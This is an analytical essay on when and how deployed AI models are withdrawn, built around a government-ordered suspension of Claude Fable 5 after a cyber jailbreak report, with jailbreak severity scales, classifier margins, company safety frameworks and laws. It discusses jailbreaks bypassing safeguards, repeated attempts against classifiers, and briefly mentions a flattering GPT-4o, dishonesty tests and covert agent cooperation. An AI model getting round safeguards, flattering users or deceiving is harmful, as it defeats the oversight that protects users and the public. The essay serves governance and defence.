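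Outsiders argued more about motives than about the jailbreak technique, and the comments described here are not evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Kahn reports that some saw the order as punishment, because President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the administration, called the order "cartoonish". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for marketing its product as if it were a munition and then objecting when the government agreed.

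Security researchers have given some general reasons not to take a developer's word about jailbreaks. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixing them, and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. Fable 5's safeguards also had known weaknesses. According to Anthropic's model card, cited by CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak.

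### Was it a false trigger?

Fable 5 may have been slightly outside its envelope, so the answer depends largely on how much harm the jailbreak could do. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. The list rates finding flaws that other models can find as low risk, and the classifiers let many such requests through. But the list puts developing exploits in a high-risk group that Fable 5 should refuse. The exploit code in Amazon's report arguably belongs in that group, although Anthropic describes the episode as a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

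It is harder to judge how much harm the technique could have done. If any attacker could have got the same help from Haiku 4.5, suspending Fable 5 protected almost nobody while hundreds of millions of people lost access to it. But Anthropic's comparison shows only that weaker models could match the findings in the report, not that the technique could produce nothing more serious. Amazon's researchers might have stopped at easy examples because those were enough to prove their point.

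Several kinds of evidence would help decide:

- A blind comparison. Independent testers would give Fable 5, with the technique, and other available models the same unfamiliar code and the same number of attempts, with no hints.
- Harder targets. If the technique also uncovered flaws that only top experts can find, the government had good grounds for concern.
- The usage logs. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so it could have searched for anyone who used the technique between 9 and 12 June.
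- The government's own file, including anything it knew about foreign interest in the model.

Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, so it would be powerful evidence if CAISI published a report saying this about the old safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an independent July test of how much it cost to jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 held. Anthropic had added a new classifier by then, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have done.

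On the public evidence, the suspension was probably a false trigger, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The order may still have been reasonable when Lutnick signed it. Under the threshold rule, an official who thinks a missed violation would be 99 times as bad as a needless suspension should suspend the model on a 1% chance of a violation. That argument is much weaker when a less disruptive response would be enough. If the first letter had exempted named organisations and their foreign staff, as the 26 June letter did for Mythos 5, many businesses could have kept working.

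Anthropic's strongest objection was that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could launch anything. CNAS agrees that every model is vulnerable in principle. A trigger that every model would meet can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The government did not say what standard it had applied. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

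### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The threshold rule also applies to single requests. Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs the user $5 and letting a harmful one through does $500 of damage on average (all of these figures are invented). The classifier should then block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. But Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. If that reduces the cost of a false alarm to $0.50, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so a good fallback model justifies a wider margin.

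To get Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

Suppose users send a million coding requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The new classifier catches 99 of them instead of 90, but it flags 3% of harmless requests instead of 2%. Each day it stops nine more harmful requests and reroutes about 10,000 more harmless ones. At $0.50 each, the extra false alarms cost about $5,000 a day, so the change is worthwhile only if a harmful request does more than about $560 of damage on average.

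The 99% figure is also less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred blocked attempts from one account should also attract attention. The figure covers only the method Amazon reported, so a new technique might succeed more often.

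The margin complicates any trigger based on jailbreaks. A prompt that gets past the classifier may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A developer with a wide margin will probably receive more reports of minor jailbreaks, because its classifier blocks more harmless requests. A regulator that treats every bypass as a violation will punish the more cautious developer.

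Anthropic can narrow the margin for people it trusts. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work in October, but that security professionals who pass a check can apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. A request to write an exploit is much less likely to be harmful when it comes from a bank's own testing team, so the same threshold lets more of that team's requests through.

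### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. Output that only an expert could sort into good and bad scores lower.
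- Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

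If the scale had existed in June, the two sides would therefore have had to settle first whether weaker models could do everything the technique allowed. If those models could, the technique would have been CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If the technique could find flaws that weaker models couldn't, the other three axes would have mattered too.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has found a critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. The rule stops a company from lowering a high score when it is about to lose sales, but the company could still score the axes too low in the first place, and the draft doesn't require anyone outside the company to do the scoring.

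### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what else attackers can use on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that lets a model do the same thing today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

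The baseline for Fable 5 has moved a long way since June. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model can build complete exploits by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but a published CAISI assessment also described GLM-5.3 as highly capable at cyber tasks. Against this baseline, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that would have scored high in June might score much lower now, even though Fable 5's own behaviour hasn't changed.

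Comparing a model with the available alternatives makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw it. Taking Fable 5 offline achieves little if attackers can download something just as good. But if every developer measures itself against the least protected model available, each has less reason to fix its own safeguards. The draft compares jailbreaks with publicly deployed resources, and it isn't clear whether these include a competitor's model that anyone can jailbreak for $300. A company that uses such a score as a trigger should record which tools it used as the baseline and on what date, because otherwise its limit will loosen over time without a deliberate decision.

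### CNAS's proposal and the missing responses

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The two sets of axes partly overlap. CNAS proposed that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and then judge its severity. These checks would have answered much of what Anthropic's comparison left open.

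| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
| Effort needed to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion, which includes how easily others can reproduce it |
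| Whether it survives beyond one message | No separate axis | Depth, from one reply to a long agent task |

Depth is a useful addition, because a real attack usually takes many steps and a technique that works for only one reply may not get an attacker far. CNAS's scheme also covers chemical and biological weapons, but it has no levels or scoring rules, so two officials could easily rate the same jailbreak differently.

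Neither proposal specifies when to withdraw a model. CNAS lists possible responses from weakest to strongest: patch the jailbreak, correct the safeguards more broadly, restrict access to people with verified identities, or cut off public access. It says higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but doesn't match responses to ratings. Anthropic commits to a response only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It would begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but doesn't say whether these could include suspension.

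Software security has had the same gap. Its standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates flaws from 0 to 10, but a company can't determine from a rating alone what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems, EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which produces a decision, such as to act immediately or keep monitoring the flaw.

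A developer could attach a deadline and a consequence to levels of the CJS scale. For example, it might give itself a week to block a CJS-2 jailbreak and 24 hours to block a CJS-3, and limit the model to approved users if it missed either deadline. If it couldn't block a CJS-4 within an hour, it would suspend the model. Training a good classifier may take longer than the shorter deadlines allow, but Anthropic can adjust its safety margin in the meantime. It could widen the margin on the first day, accepting many more refusals of harmless requests, and narrow it once the better classifier was ready.

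The scale has since spread beyond Anthropic's draft. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*), which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities in August, but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). A developer can now estimate how its peers would rate a jailbreak, but it still can't tell from public documents which rating would bring another letter from the Commerce Department.

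## What do company policies and laws require?

Large AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle the most severe risks from their models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Most of the promises in these frameworks concern launches. A promise not to release a model until it is safe does not cover what the company will do if the model turns out to be unsafe six months after release.

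METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and sorts their contents into nine elements. Nine of the 12 policies contain conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Withdrawing a model already in service isn't one of the nine elements.

A promise to withdraw a model is also harder to keep than a promise to hold back its launch. A launch gives the company an obvious moment to check its test results. After launch, somebody has to keep checking for as long as the model runs, while more customers come to depend on it.

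### How six companies decide

The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Company | Trigger | Measure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Evidence and argument in a published risk report | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk |
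| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Tests that try to bring out the model's full abilities | At High, no deployment until the risk is low enough; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", the least a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way | Tests that try to bring out the model's full abilities | Mitigation, with conditions for halting development or a planned launch |
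| Microsoft | A dangerous capability, such as advanced autonomy | Qualitative ratings from low to critical | The rating informs safeguards and deployment, with conditions for halting development or a planned launch |
| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | How much the model would help someone carry out the scenario | Stop development if the risk is critical and Meta can't mitigate it |
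| xAI (June 2026) | A risk that the company judges unacceptable | Benchmarks, expert testing and overall judgement | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable; the company may temporarily shut down a running system |

Nearly all of these triggers are capability thresholds, so neither OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o nor the Claude Code updates that made the agent forgetful would have set off any of them.

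Deadlines are rare, and they mostly apply to assessments. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and xAI fully assesses its models at least once a year. Neither company commits to restricting a model within a set number of hours or days of finding a violation, the kind of deadline a nuclear plant's technical specifications would set.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. xAI assigns "risk owners" to monitor and reduce particular risks. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group approves descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm.

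Some of these documents are changing quickly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and responding to critical safety incidents, which is more relevant to withdrawal than a launch threshold is. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company models particular attack scenarios to decide what to test.

### Anthropic's promise to "de-deploy"

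Anthropic used to have an explicit withdrawal clause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below that threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

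Suppose new tests showed that a model already on sale needed ASL-3 safeguards that it didn't have. Anthropic would have gone through these steps:

1. Act "promptly" to reduce the risk until the full safeguards were ready.
2. Use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some responses, sending requests in one field to a less capable model, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve these, and would share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.
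3. If interim measures weren't enough, "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the threshold.
4. Redeploy the model once it could meet the ASL-3 deployment standard.

This clause had a trigger, a mild response, a severe response, a fallback model and a re-entry criterion. Its only deadline was "promptly". Anthropic expected to need the severe response only rarely. The interim measures were realistic, since Anthropic later built one of them, rerouting, into Claude Fable 5.

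In version 2.2, Anthropic made two other promises about deployed models. For models that needed the ASL-3 deployment standard, it would specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was "operating within the accepted risk range", and would regularly review its performance. This comes close to defining an operating envelope, though the policy left the choice of evidence for later. Anthropic would also prepare for severe jailbreaks by running exercises and writing procedures, which would include restricting access in emergencies that it couldn't handle any other way.

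### What versions 3.0 to 3.4 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote the policy and left out the de-deployment clause, as well as the promises to specify evidence in advance and to prepare for emergency restrictions. Four revisions followed within five months, which Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) summarise in their change logs.

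| Version | Effective | Changes that bear on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Contains the de-deployment clause |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the clause; promises to delay development and deployment in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may also pause in other situations |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of a risk report |
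| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | None; revises a threshold for biological and chemical weapons and the rules for reports on single models |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | None; revises a threshold for automated research and the rules for risk reports |

Anthropic promises delays in two situations, and only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it would delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

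Outside these situations, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, but it does not commit to doing so. Pausing deployment could mean withdrawing a model from service or only postponing the next launch.

Anthropic still makes some promises that hold regardless of what competitors do, such as keeping its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections. But it no longer states what it will do with a deployed model if those safeguards fail. If its practices depart from those in a risk report, it must track noteworthy changes and disclose them, generally in a later report, which could be months away.

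Version 3.4 took effect a week after Fable 5 returned from its forced suspension, and none of the version's changes deal with suspending or restoring a model. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December 2026.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that it can't keep the overall risk low by itself. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

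Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Any trigger that the affected company measures for itself has this weakness. Removing the response is one solution. Another is to have somebody else do the measuring, which would have left the trigger in place.

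Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop commitments its competitors didn't share. Williams and Freund trace this escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

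Williams and Freund, in an analysis published with the research institute GovAI, write that they at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a published risk report will cause less outcry than a broken promise. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent, and that Anthropic will still largely evaluate its own work. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about this is better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing safeguard.

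The competition argument is stronger against pausing development than against withdrawing a model. A company that stops training new models falls further behind every month. If it instead replaces one model with an older one for three weeks, it loses sales and some customers' trust, but its researchers can keep working. Anthropic was without Fable 5 for 19 days in June and remained among the leading companies. It could therefore have dropped the promise to pause and kept the promise to de-deploy.

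One reply is that withdrawing a model achieves little if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already on sale. That would justify an exception for such cases, but not leaving out the clause for a model well ahead of the others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He instead wants legislation that would set rules for risk assessment, testing and auditing, embed evaluators in companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and regulate the pace of development generally. If every large developer had to follow the same rules, the competition argument would be much weaker.

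### xAI's two numbers

Most companies describe their limits in words, but xAI for a time published two numerical limits on behaviour. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) introduced them as thresholds that the company "may utilize", and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) still included them.

One limit, on dangerous requests, required the model to answer fewer than 5% of the restricted questions in a set about biology and chemistry. xAI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote the set, which also included harmless questions. The other limit required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

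These limits on behaviour are measurable, which is more than most frameworks offer, but they aren't demanding. A model could lie in 49 of 100 MASK tests and pass. The limit on restricted questions is stricter, but a model that is slightly too permissive could pass by luck. If the set contained 200 restricted questions (xAI doesn't give the number), a model that would answer 6% of such questions in the long run would have about a 23% chance of answering nine or fewer and meeting the limit.

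*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the framework's thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety. According to the post, xAI said that the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post objects that the limit on MASK results contained no exception for coding models. xAI probably wouldn't have needed this explanation if the model had passed comfortably, so the company seems to have reinterpreted the limit when it became inconvenient.

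xAI did not make clear whether the limits applied after launch. It called each one a criterion "for system deployment", which suggests a launch test, but it also wrote of "maintaining" the rates, which suggests a continuing duty. Both rates came from fixed sets of questions, not from real conversations. Even if the limits did apply after launch, xAI did not say what would happen if an update pushed a model past one, for example to one answer in ten.

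xAI's framework of June 2026 no longer gives either figure in its passage on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It says that the company will apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin to each risk, and that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The newer framework has more provisions for models already in service. xAI may reassess a model after a serious incident, after an update, or when it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk has changed. Its sources of warning include automatic alerts when a threshold is breached. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, xAI may shut the system down until the company has a more targeted response. This provision covers withdrawal explicitly, but "may" leaves the choice to the company, and managers could disagree about what is unjustifiable.

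### SaferAI's scores

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that an imaginary company would score 51% if it copied, for each criterion, the best practice from any of the 12 frameworks. The gap between this score and the median varies a good deal by subject.

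| Subject | Best practice combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 28% | 17% |

The largest gap is in governance, and a company could close much of it by copying its peers. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Copying would help less with risk limits, because every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

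The scoring method assumes that a company should set thresholds in pairs, one for a sign of risk and one for the safeguard that must then be in place. In an invented example, once a model outperforms expert virologists on a laboratory test, its classifier must block 99% of planted requests. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it should pause development or deployment. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions such as pausing, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

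These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague framework may act responsibly in practice. The scoring involved judgement and checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0 of its policy, so it isn't a score for the current policy.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A vendor that stops selling a hosted system to new customers but keeps serving existing ones has therefore withdrawn it without recalling it. If the vendor switches the system off for everyone, that is a recall under the Act, though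 an AI company would normally call it a withdrawal.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 9 requires the provider, the company responsible for the system, to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

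If the provider has reason to think that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create such a danger.

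Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before launch, it sets a limit of 3 percentage points on the difference between the error rates for men and women, and the software meets it. A year later, monitoring finds a difference of 7 points. The company would have good reason to think the software no longer complies, and it couldn't just record the result and keep selling. But the company chose the 3-point limit itself, and the Act doesn't state how large a breach requires a recall instead of a correction.

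The Act originally applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. Providers should therefore check the amended text rather than rely on the original dates.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

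The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. These rules have applied to providers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider doesn't do as asked, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

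This is a much clearer legal basis for forcing a withdrawal than the export controls that the US government used against Fable 5. The trigger still depends on judgement, because the Act doesn't define a level of behaviour at which concern becomes serious and substantiated. Before asking for a measure, the Commission can also negotiate with the provider and make any safeguards the provider offers legally binding. A company could in principle offer a numerical limit on its model's behaviour, which it would have to keep to once the Commission made it binding.

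The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for these providers to show that they comply. Under its Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, companies that sign must define risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may refer to a model's tendencies. A company could therefore include a limit on how often its model deceives users, but doesn't have to.

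Measure 4.2 requires a company to take appropriate measures if a risk is unacceptable or soon will be, including withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary. xAI's June framework follows this wording closely, but its list of possible measures replaces withdrawal and recall with limiting features to certain users. Its separate passage on incidents allows for a temporary shutdown, so the difference may not matter much in an emergency, but it matters more for a risk that builds up slowly and never causes a recognisable incident. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

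### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes a large frontier developer's own framework enforceable by requiring the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

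The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. xAI's December framework quotes the definition, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. None of the rollbacks AI companies have publicly described involved a risk nearly this severe. The law also doesn't let the state order a model out of service.

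SB 53 may also discourage companies from writing precise limits. A company that promises to keep its model's answer rate below 5% can be fined when the rate reaches 6%, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to exercise sound judgement. xAI removed its two numerical limits within six months of the law taking effect, though it was also rewriting its framework around the EU code, so the law may not have been the reason. SB 53 does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, because a developer must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework.

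### Bills in the US Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further than California's law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
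- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A requirement for approval before release is another launch rule. It could still help with withdrawals if the approval came with conditions and the regulator could revoke it, as with a reactor's licence. Without such conditions, an official who wanted to withdraw a deployed model would have no published standard to apply, as in June.

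### How far the texts fix a behavioural limit

No current company framework or law described here both sets a numerical limit on the behaviour of a deployed general-purpose model and specifies what must happen when the model exceeds it. xAI set numerical limits but didn't specify what must happen if a model exceeded them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy specified a response, but the trigger was the model's capability and the state of its safeguards. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to combining limits with a required response, because they require the provider to set thresholds before launch, monitor the system afterwards and act on a failure. However, the rules don't specify what the thresholds should be, and an ordinary chat assistant usually isn't a high-risk system.

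There are good reasons not to write numerical limits into law. No single error rate would be acceptable for both a homework helper and an agent that edits payment software, and any figure based on a particular test would soon be out of date. A regulator could instead require a company to have a limit, a response and a deadline for certain kinds of behaviour, and let the company propose the values. Nuclear regulation and the FDA's change plans for medical devices work roughly like this.

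The regulator would also need to approve the value of each limit and any later change to it. Otherwise, a company could set a limit so loose that its model would never break it, such as a dishonesty rate of one in two, or remove the limit when a new model was about to fail.

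## How is a model pulled, and how does it come back?

A limit is only useful if somebody can carry out the response attached to it. When an alarm goes off at 3 a.m., someone has to know they are responsible for it, have permission to act, and have another system ready to take over. A company that leaves these arrangements until an incident will respond more slowly.

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a developer should do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous, so they wrote a framework. They call the possible responses "deployment corrections" and divide the work into four stages, adapted from the way security teams handle computer break-ins:

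- Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, assigns authority and agrees fallbacks with customers.
- Monitoring and analysis: it collects data on the model and investigates alarms.
- Execution: it judges how serious the incident is, restricts or shuts down the model, and starts the fallbacks.
- Recovery and follow-up: it repairs the model, decides whether to restore it, and corrects the plan.

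They suggest that a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's systems day and night, could do much of this work. They illustrated the framework with invented scenarios but did not test it.

Later work has mostly extended the idea or catalogued what companies do. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reuses the process diagram and treats corrections as a layer of defence against risks that pre-launch tests miss. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts real incident responses, including partial ones such as halting a deployment in one country. Ansari thinks that large providers could build the rollback part of an off-switch from existing deployment tools. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still calls current response practices "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It asks for playbooks tested in operation,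 with versions for providers, deployers and regulators.

### From the alarm to the return

The table sets out the procedure for the payments company's coding agent. The job titles matter less than having a name in every row.

| Step | Who acts | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A monitor or any employee | A trigger, and a channel that reaches someone who is awake |
| Triage | Duty engineer | Logs, a schedule of planned drills, and a second check |
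| Decision | Security duty officer | Written authority to stop the agent without asking |
| Containment | Security duty officer | A rehearsed way to cancel credentials and hold queued tasks |
| Fallback | Tools manager | An older agent or a manual process with enough capacity |
| Notice | Tools manager | A contact list in order of urgency, and draft messages |
| Investigation | Quality lead | Saved logs and a working copy of the withdrawn version |
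| Return | Reviewers from outside the product team | Re-entry criteria |

Triage classifies an alarm as real, false, or what O'Brien and colleagues call a benign positive, where the monitor has correctly detected something the company is doing on purpose. The payments company, for example, plants dangerous commands every week to test its filter. Without a schedule of these drills, the duty engineer might shut down the agent over a drill or, worse, dismiss a real attack as one.

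Containment stops harm from spreading, and repair can come later. For an agent that may be under an attacker's control, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends cancelling its credentials, blocking its outgoing connections, freezing its queues and saving a copy of its working environment. It also recommends preserving the logs, conversations and memory. Restarting the agent before saving these may destroy the only evidence of what went wrong.

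Keeping the model available only to trusted customers is a compromise that can fail. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but removes it for everyone after realising that the leaked model could help attackers break into those customers' accounts.

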